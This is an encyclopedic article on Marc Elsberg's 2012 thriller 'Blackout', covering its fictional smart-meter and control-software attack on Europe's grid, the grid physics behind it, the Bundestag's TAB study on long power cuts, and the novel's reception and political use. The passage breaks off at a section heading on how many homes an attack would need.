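# Marc Elsberg's novel "Blackout" (2012) and the collapse of Europe's power grid

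## What happens in the novel, and how does its attack work?

*Blackout – Morgen ist es zu spät* ("Blackout: Tomorrow Will Be Too Late") is a thriller by the Austrian writer Marc Elsberg in which attackers cut off most of Europe's electricity in the middle of winter. A blackout here is an uncontrolled loss of electricity over a wide area, rather than a local fault or a planned cut. Elsberg, a Viennese born in 1967, had been a newspaper columnist and a creative director in advertising. Blanvalet published the German edition in 2012, and an English translation followed in 2017. Elsberg (2012) sets his invented characters among real companies, such as the Italian utility Enel and the German grid operator Amprion. In a notice at the front, the publisher disclaims any factual accuracy but says the processes in the book are realistic and could exist in this or a similar form.

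### How a grid keeps its balance

A power grid stores almost no electricity. Power stations have to generate, at every moment, as much as consumers draw, and the grid frequency shows whether they are doing so. Alternating current in Europe cycles 50 times a second (50 hertz), at a rate set by the speed of the large generators. If many consumers drop off at once, the turbines go on pushing with the same force against less resistance, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises. If consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and it falls. In the first moments, before any control system reacts, the relation is roughly:

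rate of change of frequency = 50 Hz × (generation − consumption) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotating machines)

Suppose the machines of a large grid hold 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy. If 15 gigawatts of consumption vanish in an instant, the frequency starts to climb by a quarter of a hertz per second, but if that drop is spread over an hour, the power stations have ample time to reduce their output. A load-altering attack, which disturbs a grid by switching consumers on or off, therefore has to switch a great many of them at nearly the same time.

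Excess speed can tear a generator apart, so protective equipment disconnects a power station when the frequency rises too high. When the frequency falls too low, other equipment cuts off blocks of consumers until the remaining plants can supply the rest. These measures protect the machines, but each one changes the balance of supply and demand for everyone still connected. Power lines also have protection, which the energy news site pvbuzz, in *researchers unveil truth about hackers and grid instability*, compares to the circuit breakers in a household panel. When an overloaded component trips, its load passes to other parts of the network, which may trip in turn, in what is called a cascading failure.

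A cascade can spread across borders because most of continental Europe forms one synchronous area, a group of connected national grids that share a single frequency. A disturbance in one country therefore reaches all of them. The same connections normally let countries cover one another's shortages. In the novel's example, Slovak nuclear plants supply Austrian homes on evenings when Austria's rivers run low.

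### The first stage: household meters

The story begins on a Friday evening in February, with consumption at its daily peak. The grid is already under strain because low rivers have almost halved Italy's hydroelectric output and Russia has been restricting gas deliveries for three weeks. In the control centre of Terna, the Italian grid operator, Valentina Condotto sees the frequency jump without warning. Automatic protection then disconnects Sicily and nearly everything north of Lazio and the Abruzzi, leaving more than thirty million people without power. Surplus power surges into the rest of the Italian grid, and much of the south shuts down too.

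Condotto's warning display marks healthy grids green, troubled ones yellow and blacked-out ones red. Parts of southern Switzerland turn yellow, which makes sense, but Sweden also turns yellow, which puzzles her colleague. Sweden belongs to a separate Nordic synchronous area that exchanges power with the continent over direct-current links, so a jump in the Italian frequency could not by itself bring down the Swedish grid. The coincidence suggests a second origin, but the operators blame the winter weather.

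Jochen Pewalski heads the control room at Brauweiler, near Cologne, which coordinates the northern half of the continental grid. Twenty minutes after the first Italian reports, its board shows outages in Italy, Switzerland, most of Scandinavia, and parts of France, Austria and the Balkans. Pewalski has his staff reroute power, shut down some plants, start others and cut off consumers. Finally, he tries to disconnect Germany's grid from its neighbours' but fails. Within 45 minutes, almost all of Europe has lost power except the Iberian peninsula and parts of Britain.

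Piero Manzano, a Milanese computer specialist and former hacker, discovers the cause. He wrecked his car when the traffic lights went out, and at about one in the morning he notices that the street lamps are on again but his flat is still dark. His smart meter, an electricity meter that exchanges data with the utility and accepts its commands, shows the code KL 956739, which orders a complete disconnection. Manzano knows the meter's command codes because he read them out years earlier with a modified computer, out of curiosity. Other codes make the meter report consumption, limit the household to 200 watts, or restore full supply.

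*Blackout* gives a plausible explanation for this command. An American company makes the meters for both the United States and Italy, and American utilities use functions that Italian ones do not. The disconnect command is missing from the Italian manual but still works. Because nobody in Italy is supposed to use it, the meter does not notify the utility when it takes effect. Manzano types in the code for reconnection, his refrigerator starts to hum, and he does the same for his neighbour. In the novel, the function was built in at the factory and the intruders only had to call it up, though some summaries describe the code as malicious software that the attackers planted on the meter.

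The attackers cut power to households in order to destabilize the grid. *A Validation of the Attack on the Power Grid* (2021), a conference paper on the novel, distinguishes the immediate effect of such an attack, homes without power, from its consequences, an imbalance that can cause blackouts in places that weren't attacked. The paper also examines the engineering question of whether the imbalance would be large enough in reality.

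### Why the power stays off

Power can return quickly even after a sudden collapse. If much of Europe still had electricity, the working grids could supply neighbouring regions and reconnect them fairly quickly. After a total failure, operators need a black start, which means restarting power plants and rebuilding the grid without electricity from outside. Coal and nuclear plants are poorly suited to this because they need power to start and take hours or days to return. Hydroelectric plants can start without outside power. An energy lobbyist in the German interior ministry explains to the minister that operators usually build small grids around individual plants, hold each at a stable frequency, enlarge them, and then synchronise and join them. He expects most regions to have electricity by morning.

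The second stage of the attack defeats this plan, and Elsberg shows it working before any of the characters understand it. In the hydroelectric plant at Ybbs-Persenbeug on the Danube, the engineer Herwig Oberstätter is standing above three generators when their sound changes. He radios the control room, where the screens show the frequency falling. To Oberstätter the machines sound as if they are running too fast, as they would if a mass of consumers had just disappeared. The control room sends more water through the turbines, which is the standard response to a falling frequency. But the real frequency is rising, so the extra water drives the generators even harder. They shake and begin to jump before an emergency shutdown stops them.

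Both men give honest accounts, but only one can be right. The operators respond correctly to a false reading, which makes the fault much harder to find than an ordinary breakdown.

Plants of this type are among the most important for a black start, so Oberstätter's crew spends three hours on telephone calls and simulations before trying again. The attempt halts almost at once because a screen shows a warning of a possible short circuit in one component. Two men go down to inspect it, which delays the restart by at least another hour. Elsewhere, western Austria's grid drops out again after an attempted restart, and some German municipal utilities restore a basic supply for a while but repeatedly lose it. On Saturday morning about 70 per cent of Germany is still without electricity.

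Manzano eventually finds that the troubled power stations all run control software from the same fictional company, Talaefer, as security executive Sergej Epp recounts in *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2019). Such a control system, often called SCADA, is the software and hardware that operators use to monitor and run a plant. Evidence in the story suggests that Talaefer's chief architect built a hidden way into the product before its release. The attackers therefore did not have to break into each power station from outside, because the operators had installed the weakness along with the software.

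The meters may also hinder recovery. A utility that restores power to Manzano's district can light the street lamps, but homes under a disconnect command draw nothing, and a small restarting grid needs predictable consumption. The attackers later destroy switchgear and transmission lines, according to *Blackout* (2017) on the review site Crime Fiction Lover, and corrected software cannot repair that damage.

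### Manzano, the authorities and the attackers

After finding the code, Manzano describes it in a technical forum and calls Enel, where nobody answers. On Saturday morning he approaches a police officer who has spent the night listening to people blame aliens, Freemasons, foreign powers or the position of the planets, and who assumes he is another of them. When Manzano films his own statement so that somebody will have to answer for ignoring it, the officer seizes the phone and deletes the recording. The scene is partly comic, but with every line busy and dozens of theories to choose from, the officer has no way to recognise the correct one.

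After further failures, Manzano gets a hearing from François Bollard, an investigator at Europol, the European Union's police agency. Investigators soon find emails on Manzano's laptop that seem to connect him with the attackers, and he becomes a suspect. He flees with Lauren Shannon, a young American who works for CNN in Paris, and keeps looking for the people responsible. In *Marc Elsberg, Blackout*, a review for the University of Trier, Lara Hausknecht observes that he is caught between the hackers and the authorities because he was the first to recognise the attack.

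The novel also follows the damage as it spreads beyond this chase, which Elsberg describes with help from a study by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. Water, fuel and cash run out, looting begins and cholera breaks out. At the Saint-Laurent nuclear plant in France, one of a reactor's three emergency diesel generators fails on the first evening. The generators power the cooling, which a reactor needs even after it shuts down because it still produces heat. The plant's diesel stocks are meant to last at least a week. By the later chapters, several European nuclear plants are close to disaster.

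The attackers appear in short scenes set in a command centre. On the first night, one of them wishes he could see the darkened continent from the International Space Station, and he thinks at least two thirds of it has already lost power. He expects people to treat the outage as an adventure at first, then to compare it with war reports from distant countries, and finally to understand that history is starting over. He and his associates make no demand that a government could meet. The trade journal Power Magazine, in *Blackout* (2017), calls them an international group of Luddites, or opponents of modern technology, who want to destroy industrial civilisation and have planned two weeks of total outage to cripple the European Union. A less favourable *Publishers Weekly* review, carried by Apple Books, finds only hackers with "vague dreams of disrupting the world order". Crime Review's *Blackout*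 points out that the armed forces face an act of war but cannot retaliate because they don't know who committed it.

The attack then spreads to the United States and, according to Power Magazine, Japan. Before the authorities close in on the group, one of its members travels from Turkey to Brussels, which Epp finds hard to believe on a continent without flights. Large parts of Europe are wholly or partly without power for more than two weeks. Civilisation survives, but the loss of life and the damage are enormous.

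### The disturbance of 4 November 2006

As the board turns red, one of Pewalski's operators groans, "This is worse than 2006," recalling a real event. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German company E.ON switched off an extra-high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass safely from the Papenburg shipyard to the sea. As Elsberg retells it, E.ON had not warned the neighbouring grids. The current moved to other routes and overloaded the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, which tripped, and lines then failed across Europe. The continental grid split into three zones with different frequencies. Each zone then had to balance itself, with too much generation where power had been flowing out and too little where it had been flowing in. By the novel's count, about fifteen million people lost power, and the operators needed a little over an hour and a half to restore normal operation.

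Elsberg takes the mechanism from this episode: a local change redistributes power in a way nobody had planned for, and automatic protection acts faster than people can confer. He also bases the operators' confidence on it. His crisis managers remember a frightening evening that ended well, and Italians remember a national blackout in 2003 that was over within a day. Brauweiler's first estimate this time is at least four or five hours.

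The novel's blackout differs from the one in 2006 in its cause and in what still works afterwards. In 2006, E.ON made a single mistake and had every reason to help correct it. Elsberg's attackers choose a cold evening at peak demand, strike where the utility receives no notice, and can strike again when power returns. In 2006, much of the continent still had electricity, the power stations were intact, and operators could trust their instruments. In the novel, Europe has none of these advantages. Frauke Michelsen, the civil servant responsible for crisis management in Berlin, realizes on the first night that every emergency plan she knows assumes help from outside the stricken area, which is now very far away.

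## What was the book based on, and how does it compare with the Bundestag's study?

Much of the setting of *Blackout* is real, including the hydroelectric plant at Ybbs-Persenbeug and the Brauweiler control centre. Elsberg describes the plant's 460-metre dam, its Kaplan turbines and the 34 kilometres of the Danube that back up behind it. He also mentions the control centre's founding in 1928, the 220 and 380 kilovolt lines it runs, and the ten countries whose power exchanges it coordinates. A writer could find most of these details in public documents.

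Elsberg needed to talk to people to learn what utilities and security agencies don't publish. He interviewed intelligence and computer security officials, according to WordDisk's *Blackout (Elsberg novel)*, a copy of an older encyclopedia article. The article doesn't name the officials or specify which parts of the plot came from them and which Elsberg invented.

The Austrian newspaper Kurier (2022) calls Elsberg's research extensive. It quotes him in an article about possible interruptions to Russian gas supplies, where he points out that people can prepare and plan for a shortage. The attack in his novel allows no such preparation. In Deutsche Telekom's interview *Marc Elsberg*, he says that he has kept two weeks' food at home since he researched the book. The outage in the novel lasts slightly longer.

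### The study and its dates

*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), a study for TAB, also examined an outage lasting at least two weeks. The German parliament's Interior Committee had asked how a long and widespread power cut would affect critical infrastructure, the services a society depends on, such as water, communications and health care. According to TAB's description of the project, the committee was particularly interested in failures that might spread across state and national borders. The committee for education, research and technology assessment then commissioned the study. Thomas Petermann led it, with Harald Bradke, Arne Lüllmann, Maik Poetzsch and Ulrich Riehm.

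The project ran from 2008 to 2010, and its final report, TAB's working report 141, is dated November 2010. The research committee accepted the report in April 2011, and parliament printed it that month as paper 17/5672. The two committees discussed it in public on 25 May 2011. Elsberg's novel came out in 2012, so he could have read the whole study before then. The dates do not show whether the study shaped his story early on or later confirmed what he had already written.

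Similarities between the two texts don't settle the matter either, because much of the material was already in circulation. Federal and state authorities had rehearsed a long power cut in a 2004 crisis exercise. In the public session recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll 41. Sitzung* (2011), Petermann also mentioned a 1990s study that predicted near-catastrophic conditions within hours, and a more recent "green book" in which members of the Interior Committee concluded that nobody could really control such a disaster. A novelist researching power cuts around 2010 could have reached many of TAB's conclusions from other sources.

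An expert from the Federal Office for Information Security was invited to the session but could not reach Berlin because the city's airports were closed. The chairwoman, Ulla Burchardt, recalled that a recent power cut in the Bundestag's building had disrupted members' constituency offices around the country.

### How the researchers worked

Petermann and colleagues assume that the power fails for at least two weeks across several German states, and work out what would stop functioning and when. They commissioned expert reports, examined earlier outages and reviewed the law on disaster relief. For each sector, they asked how long its reserves would last and what the authorities could do once those ran out. Their timeline consists of reasoned estimates. They say that hardly anyone had modelled the effects of a long outage on water systems, and they call their own assessment of telecommunications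 highly uncertain.

The Bundestag's study lists technical faults, human error, crime, terrorism, epidemics and extreme weather as possible causes of the outage. Petermann told the committees that most possible causes would not interrupt the power supply for long, and that an outage would last for weeks only if central components, such as the transmission network's transformers, failed permanently. The study cannot confirm that Elsberg's attack would work, because it assumes a long outage, whereas the novel has to explain how one could happen.

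Petermann and colleagues also assume a blackout over a much smaller area than Elsberg, who cuts power to nearly all of Europe. In their scenario, neighbouring regions still have electricity, and much of the disaster response depends on them. For instance, airlines divert flights to working airports, and companies truck in food from outside.

### What fails, and when

The study covers seven fields, with prisons as a case study of a public institution. Its estimates give roughly this sequence:

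| Field | First hours | First days | End of the first week and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones and internet | Landline phones fail at once; mobile networks overload within minutes | Nearly all remaining services stop; federal government networks last two to three days | A general restart is practically impossible |
| Transport and fuel | Electric trains stop; junctions block; most filling stations close | Private car traffic falls rapidly after 24 hours | Some buses run; larger airports keep up basic operations |
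| Water and sewage | Pumps stop; many reserves cover a few hours at most | Washing, cooking and flushing become difficult | Toilets clog; the risks of disease and fire grow |
| Food | Most food processing stops | Few warehouses have backup power for more than two days; shop shelves empty | Supplies remain very uneven despite public kitchens |
| Health care | Hospitals switch to generators | After 24 hours, care is clearly impaired; most surgeries and pharmacies close | Medical care breaks down widely |
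| Cash and payments | Cash machines and electronic payments fail | Many of the banks that stayed open close | Cash runs short |
| Prisons | Generators maintain basic functions; prisoners stay in their cells | Fuel lasts a few days | Authorities may have to evacuate |

Telephones matter most to everyone trying to manage the disaster. In a 2015 talk, Riehm gave more precise figures for how long the networks' backup power lasts: between 15 minutes and eight hours for mobile base stations and local landline exchanges, and up to four days for the larger switching centres. Digital telephones also need their own power supply, unlike old analogue ones.

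Real outages show how much such differences can matter. Most landlines in Ontario kept working during the August 2003 outage, which affected 50 million people in North America. In November 2005, heavy snow cut power to about 250,000 people in the Münsterland region of Germany. Of 591 residents surveyed there, 88 per cent could not use their landline and 73 per cent could not use a mobile phone. Some people got out their old analogue telephones. Battery radios became a main source of news in both places, and Petermann and colleagues expect the same in a longer outage.

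New equipment can make the problem worse. When the Bundestag's study appeared, the German emergency services were replacing their analogue radio network with a digital one. The old relay stations had backup power for four to eight hours, but the batteries in the new base stations lasted only two. Elsberg builds his plot on a similar trade-off, in which smart meters give a utility closer control of its network but also give attackers a way in.

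Fuel is a less obvious problem because Germany has plenty of it. The law requires large oil reserves, and most of the petrol and diesel is in tanks above ground, from which gravity can fill a tanker lorry without electric pumps. The difficulty is distributing it. Hospitals, waterworks, prisons, farms and telephone exchanges all need diesel for their generators at about the same time, and officials have to share it out over blocked roads with hardly any working telephones. Sticher (2011), in slides for a workshop on outage scenarios, expects fuel shortages and failing generators after two to three days. UKERC, a British energy research centre, describes similar "tipping points", at which an important sector runs out of backup power and the damage elsewhere suddenly increases.

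Generators on livestock farms usually have fuel for only about 24 hours. After that, workers would have to feed, water and ventilate by hand, which is impossible in a building with several thousand pigs or chickens. Where ventilation fails as soon as the power goes out, many animals may die within hours.

Hospitals hold out better than most other services, so patients go there when nursing homes and dialysis centres close. Meanwhile, hospitals cannot discharge anyone who needs help at home. Insulin, stored blood and dialysis fluid run short during the first week, and by the end of it the researchers expect many people to suffer harm or die. *Ohne Strom in die Katastrophe* (2011), a press release from KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, describes a faster decline, with batteries and generator fuel running out after some hours and intensive care barely able to continue. In the study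 itself, hospitals can keep up limited operations for several days.

Petermann and colleagues conclude that after only a few days nobody could guarantee essential goods and services throughout the affected area. The state could then no longer meet its constitutional duty to protect its citizens' lives. They say the probability of such an outage may be minimal, but its consequences "would amount to a national catastrophe", which even a full mobilisation could only soften. In its preface to the printed version, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011), the committee says, slightly more cautiously, that the consequences could at least come close to a national catastrophe.

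The proposed remedies include giving selected filling stations their own generators and specially equipping one food shop for every 10,000 inhabitants. The more ambitious proposal is to let local generators, preferably renewable ones, keep supplying hospitals and waterworks as small separate grids while the main grid is down.

### Where the novel goes further

*Blackout* begins much as the study would predict. The traffic lights go out in Milan, cars collide, and a lorry crushes a small car at a junction. Its driver tries to call an ambulance but has no signal. Petermann and colleagues expect blocked junctions, fatal accidents and overloaded mobile networks in the first minutes. The novel's later shortages of fuel, food and cash also fit the study's timeline.

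Elsberg is more specific about disease than the study. The study's summary warns that illnesses will increasingly spread as toilets clog and people can no longer wash, but it names no particular disease. In the novel, cholera breaks out. Bad sanitation lets cholera spread, but somebody has to bring in the bacterium first, so an outbreak in central Europe within two weeks is a much bolder prediction than a general rise in infections.

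The nuclear plot, with its failing generator at Saint-Laurent, goes furthest beyond the study. The printed report has no chapter on nuclear plants. Its seven fields are services that people use, and it mainly mentions power stations as the source of the lost supply. Elsberg did have a recent example. In March 2011, after the study was completed but before the novel was published, a tsunami cut off the power for cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima shows that a reactor without cooling power is a real danger, but not that generators would fail at several European plants during the same fortnight.

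The study is more optimistic than the novel about air travel. Epp doubted the attacker's journey to Brussels because there were no flights, but Petermann and colleagues think the larger German airports have enough emergency power and fuel to maintain basic operations for two weeks, with a limited number of take-offs and landings. In their scenario, though, aircraft can fly to places that still have electricity.

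### Would society break down?

The publisher's blurb describes panic buying, looting and mass unrest. Petermann and colleagues expect some people to become more reckless, aggressive and violent, but others to cooperate and help one another, which would give them the sense that they could cope. They call common assumptions about an apathetic, antisocial or panicking public "largely questionable", and they want authorities to treat citizens as competent people who can contribute to the response. They also admit that researchers had not adequately studied behaviour in long disasters.

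The sociologist Daniel Lorenz, who worked at a disaster research centre at the University of Kiel, gives a more detailed account. His *Kritische Infrastrukturen aus Sicht der Bevölkerung* (2010) divides behaviour during power cuts into three phases. People's immediate reactions come first, solidarity and self-organisation come second, and scarcity, conflict and looting appear only in the third. One of the attackers in Elsberg's novel expects much the same progression.

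The evidence for any such sequence is thin. Lorenz found only a few studies of behaviour in power cuts, which used different methods in different countries, and he had to fill the gaps with research on other kinds of disaster. The best-known case of looting, in New York in 1977, also fits the sequence badly, because it began on the first night of an outage that lasted about a day. Duration alone cannot explain it, so conditions in the city before the outage must have mattered as well. Sticher treats the issue as open in her slides. She notes that people will have a lot of time and live close together, but puts a question mark after "increase in tensions".

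Lorenz better explains why a modern power cut is dangerous. In the 1930s an outage was a minor nuisance because people still had the tools, skills and habits for living without electricity. They have since lost most of these, and little has replaced them. A reliable supply hastens the loss, and Petermann told parliament that the average German went without power for less than 20 minutes a year. Lorenz calls this a vulnerability paradox, because the safer people feel, the worse a real failure hits them. APuZ (2024), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, applies the same idea to Germany's unusually stable grid.

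Looting and unrest of the kind Elsberg describes are therefore plausible in some places, particularly after the first week. The research gives no reason to expect them everywhere, and it suggests that neighbours would help each other a lot. The novel shows some of this help too. After the crash in Milan, the lorry driver pulls at the wrecked door while a crowd stands and stares, and later that night Manzano restores his neighbour's electricity along with his own.

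On 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to high-voltage cables near the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households lost electricity in freezing weather, and the last got it back on 7 January, after more than four days. Shops should have been emptying and hospitals struggling by then, according to the study's timeline.

The outage is a weak test of that timeline because the rest of Berlin still had power. A family without heating could stay with friends a few stops away, buy food and charge their phones there. Emergency crews could bring generators and diesel from other districts and move patients to hospitals that worked normally. Repair teams had only one damaged site and could reconnect it to a working grid. Petermann and colleagues describe a blackout in which everyone runs out of diesel in the same few days and help has to come from several states away. No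 outage in Germany has yet caused those conditions. The Iberian blackout of 2025 covered a far larger area, but it ended within about a day, before most of the shortages in the study would have begun.

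## How was the book received, and what influence did it have?

Much of the sales of *Blackout* came after its first year. According to an online encyclopedia article on Elsberg, the novel peaked at second place on the bestseller list of the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* in July 2013, and it was still appearing on the list a decade later.

The sales figures all come from people who wrote, published or promoted the book. The English publisher, Penguin, gave the first total, and Blanvalet gave the number of weeks the book spent on the *Spiegel* list in its blurb for the 2021 edition. A crime festival gave another total in a press release, APA-OTS's *Der Österreichische Krimipreis 2026 geht an Marc Elsberg!* (2026). The highest numbers are on Elsberg's own website, in the undated *The success story*.

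| Date | Sales and translations | Weeks on the *Spiegel* list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | One million copies worldwide; fifteen languages | | Penguin |
| October 2021 | | Almost 200 | Blanvalet |
| August 2026 | Over 1.8 million copies in German-speaking countries; over a dozen languages | "Several years" | APA-OTS |
| Undated | More than two million copies | More than 280 | Marc Elsberg |

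The last two totals are compatible if most of the buyers live in German-speaking countries. Both are lower limits, so subtracting one from the other does not give the sales abroad. Weeks on a bestseller list do not measure copies sold, because the list only ranks books against one another. The two counts of weeks suggest that *Blackout* spent more than 80 further weeks on the list after October 2021, when it was nearly ten years old. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the gas shortage that followed made Germans worry about power cuts in the winter of 2022/23, which may have helped keep the book there.

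The novel has been adapted for television and the stage. W&B Television made the series, starring Moritz Bleibtreu, for the streaming service Joyn and the broadcaster SAT.1. Oliver Rihs and Lancelot von Naso directed it. In October 2021, Blanvalet published an 896-page tie-in "premium edition" with pictures from the series, an interview about filming during the pandemic, and a new short story by Elsberg that begins ten years after the blackout.

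### The science book award

*Blackout* won the entertainment category of the 2012 science book of the year awards from *Bild der Wissenschaft*, a German popular science magazine. Publishers mention this award more often than any other the novel has received. A jury of science journalists chooses the winners in several categories each year. The entertainment category is for the book that presents its subject in the most gripping way, so Blanvalet advertises the novel as the magazine's "most exciting" science book.

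The award therefore reflects what journalists thought of the book as reading. The jury did not simulate a power grid or inspect any meters, so the prize is not evidence that the attack would work. According to the encyclopedia article, the magazine called the plot "well researched and realistically portrayed", but this is also a reviewer's opinion.

Many descriptions of the award contain mistakes. Penguin Random House, the American publisher, leaves out the magazine and the category and calls the novel "Scientific Book of the Year in Germany", which sounds like a national honour for research. A biography on the European Commission's website credits *Blackout*, *Zero*, *Helix* and *Greed* with the award, but Elsberg's own site lists it only for *Blackout* and *Zero*. *Helix* and *Greed* won a prize for economic crime thrillers from the consultancy Ebner Stolz.

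Some reference works list *Blackout*'s award, the German magazine's *Wissensbuch des Jahres*, under the name of an Austrian prize, the *Wissenschaftsbuch des Jahres*. The two are easy to confuse because Elsberg is Austrian and both names could be translated as "science book of the year". One review wrongly says that a "German Scientific Society" gave the award and dates it to 2014, probably because *Zero* won the same category that year.

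In August 2026 the organisers of the Austrian Crime Fiction Prize named Elsberg that year's winner, the eighth since the prize began, and scheduled the ceremony for 18 October in Velden, Carinthia. More than a hundred booksellers, bloggers and journalists who specialise in crime fiction had voted. Like the science book award, the prize is for storytelling. It goes to an author, rather than a single book, for crime novels that are convincing in content and style, show the genre's social relevance and start new developments in it.

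### What the critics thought

The reviews quoted on booksellers' pages are almost all enthusiastic. Abbey's, an Australian bookshop, quotes Marcel Berlins of *The Times*, who called the novel "a dazzling debut", and the thriller writer Lee Child, who said "this will happen one day". The German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* found the story compelling because it was not unrealistic. The American library journal *Booklist* was less enthusiastic, describing the novel as part Dan Brown-style chase and part eco-thriller, but expected it to get people talking.

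Publishers pick these lines to sell books, so they are a poor guide to what the average critic thought. They are also inaccurate in places. *Blackout* was the first book published under the name Elsberg, but its author had already published novels under his real name, Marcus Rafelsberger. The description on the Abbey's page shortens the outage to a week.

Critics who had reservations still tended to admire the research. The *Publishers Weekly* review on Apple Books praises Elsberg's picture of how life could break down without electricity, with food riots, leaking nuclear plants and even military coups. But the reviewer thinks the tension suffers because Elsberg spends so little time on the attackers and what they want. Hausknecht concedes that the novel sometimes strains for effect but recommends it because it shows how dangerous a failure in a networked system can be.

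Others find the characters thin and say the prose reads like a film script. Both criticisms fit the opening chapters. Each short scene starts with the name of a place, such as Milan, Rome or Brauweiler, and cuts away at a moment of danger. Elsberg introduces three of his first four experts and operators by their job and years of service: Valentina Condotto has been at Terna for three years, Herwig Oberstätter at his power plant for nine, and Jochen Pewalski in his control room for more than thirty. They then watch their instruments and explain the grid, and readers learn more about Oberstätter's generators than about him.

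Elsberg's technique of cutting between control rooms suits the subject, because no one person could witness all of a disturbance that crosses Europe in minutes. The reader sees that the Italians, Austrians and Germans have the same problem before any of them know it, which a novel that stayed with one well-drawn character could not show. The drawback is that his characters mostly exist to be in the right place, which also helps explain why officials and teachers find the book so easy to use as an illustration.

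### How officials have used the book

On 24 August 2016 the German interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, presented a new civil defence plan, the *Konzeption Zivile Verteidigung*. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that day that he had cited *Blackout* to illustrate how vulnerable the power supply was.

The plan covers natural disasters as well as attacks, and its best-known recommendation was that people keep ten days' provisions at home. *Prepared for any emergency* (2016), an article on deutschland.de, recounts that critics accused the minister of scaremongering. He replied that everyone hoped to avoid a large crisis but that it made sense to prepare for one "in an appropriate and cool-headed way". Bringing a thriller with cholera and failing reactors into that argument was risky, but many Germans knew the book.

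The novel gave de Maizière a quick way to explain a danger that his officials already knew about, but his mention of it does not show that it shaped the plan. He mentioned it while presenting a finished document, and he said the plan had been revised because the last one dated from 1995. German officials had been rehearsing and studying long power cuts since well before 2012, and parliament had already published the TAB study.

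By 2021, officials approved of the book enough to write for its premium edition. Jochen Homann, who then headed the federal network regulator, contributed an essay called "BLACKOUT – still highly topical". Armin Schuster, president of BBK, the federal civil protection office, wrote another, whose title means "From the specialist niche into the public debate". Michael Häupl, a former mayor of Vienna, and the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar also contributed. BBK also let Blanvalet reprint some of its recipes for cooking during a power cut, according to the credits in the e-book version.

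Schuster's title points to the most plausible kind of influence. A civil protection office has trouble getting people to read its leaflets, and this novel on the same subject had a huge readership. But an essay in a commercial edition is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because the publisher invited contributors who would recommend the book and BBK gained a new audience for its advice. Homann's essay is also an endorsement, from a regulator, and does not show that his agency changed any rule because of the novel.

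Specialists also use the novel as a teaching example. In *Hinführung zum Thema*, the introduction to a book on crisis risks, Voßschmidt asks what a long power cut would do to the water supply, food shops and the state. He then turns to heat, drought and storms, and cites *Blackout* to illustrate how cascade effects can multiply such risks. He applies the novel's chain of failures to climate change, although hackers set it off in the book.

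All of this shows that people used the book, but its influence is harder to prove. Proving that it influenced policy would require a record of somebody changing a plan, a budget or an exercise because of the novel. Evidence of its influence on the public would have to come from a survey comparing how readers and non-readers prepare for power cuts, because sales figures can't show this. The mentions by ministers and agency heads do show that senior officials considered the scenario respectable enough to be publicly associated with, which is rare for a thriller.

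### Does it spread fear?

Elsberg rejects the idea that he writes against technology. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, he calls himself "a big fan of progress" and says that growing hostility to technology, particularly in German-speaking countries, worries him. He wants to draw attention to aspects of a development that have received too little critical analysis, without condemning the development itself. When the interviewer brought up the slogan "Is progress a step backwards?", he said his publisher had thought of it and deliberately phrased it as an open question.

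The plot supports Elsberg here. The attackers are the ones who want to end industrial civilisation, and the novel's 800 pages show how terrible that would be. He says in the interview that a blackout reminds people what they have to lose, but that somebody has to create it first.

His two weeks of food reflect the same outlook. He says this is the officially recommended amount and that an earlier generation kept just as much in the pantry. The supply is modest, only a few days more than the German plan of 2016 recommends. He thinks people with reserves of food, money or friends can live more relaxed and therefore more optimistic lives.

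One objection to blackout stories is that they can frighten people about the wrong things. In his editorial for APuZ, Jacob Hirsch warns that politicians and media increasingly use the prospect of a blackout to stir up fear, although one is not particularly likely. In the same issue, Tobias Haas and Daniel Häfner trace the habit back to the 1970s. In 1975 Hans Filbinger, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, predicted that the lights would go out by 1980 at the latest unless a nuclear power station was built at Wyhl. Protesters stopped the plant, and the predicted blackout did not happen.

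Opponents of renewable energy later took over the argument. Haas and Häfner counted the articles about blackouts on the website of *Deutschland-Kurier*, a free newspaper close to the far-right party AfD, and found eight in 2021, 36 in 2022 and about 60 in 2023. When Dresden lost power in 2021, for reasons unconnected with green energy policy, the paper left the cause open but called the outage a foretaste of what that policy would soon bring to all of Germany. Julian Genner and Florian Spissinger, also in APuZ, argue that blackouts are a useful subject for the political right because they look purely technical, so warnings about the grid can bring demands about migration or Russia to people who would not otherwise listen.

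The grid in *Blackout* collapses because criminals exploit meters and control software, so the novel does not make the case against wind and solar power. Haas and Häfner do not show that novels cause the fear, because their examples come from politics, business and the press. But they do identify a newer element in the debate, the expectation that public order would collapse into something like civil war. Elsberg depicts such a collapse vividly through riots and coups, and whatever his intentions, a reader can remember these images and forget who caused the outage.

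Haas and Häfner cite some evidence on the other side, a survey in three Berlin districts in which about 87 per cent of respondents said they would tend to share scarce goods such as water or batteries with strangers during a blackout. The survey's researchers cautioned that people like to give answers that make them look good, so the true figure is probably lower.

Elsberg also shows people helping one another. On the first night, the camerawoman Lauren Shannon films Parisians lending one another food and carrying shopping upstairs for elderly neighbours, as well as a hospital whose emergency power works perfectly. In the newsroom the next morning, she suggests opening the report with the human dramas and ending it by asking whether worse is to come.

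## Could such an attack black out Europe, and what have real events shown?

Steven Näf and Lorenz Hilty examined whether an attack like the novel's could technically cause a blackout as large as Elsberg's in *A Validation of the Attack on the Power Grid*, which they presented at a conference in Berlin in September 2021. The paper concentrates on the immediate disconnection of homes rather than on the consequences, which range from an unstable grid to failing telephones, traffic and food supplies.

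An attacker's ability to cut power to homes through their meters depends mostly on how the meters work and how well the utility protects them. Whether this causes a wider blackout depends on how many homes lose power at once, how much power they were using and how the grid's automatic protection responds. An attacker could therefore disconnect every targeted home without causing a wider blackout.

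### How many homes would it take?

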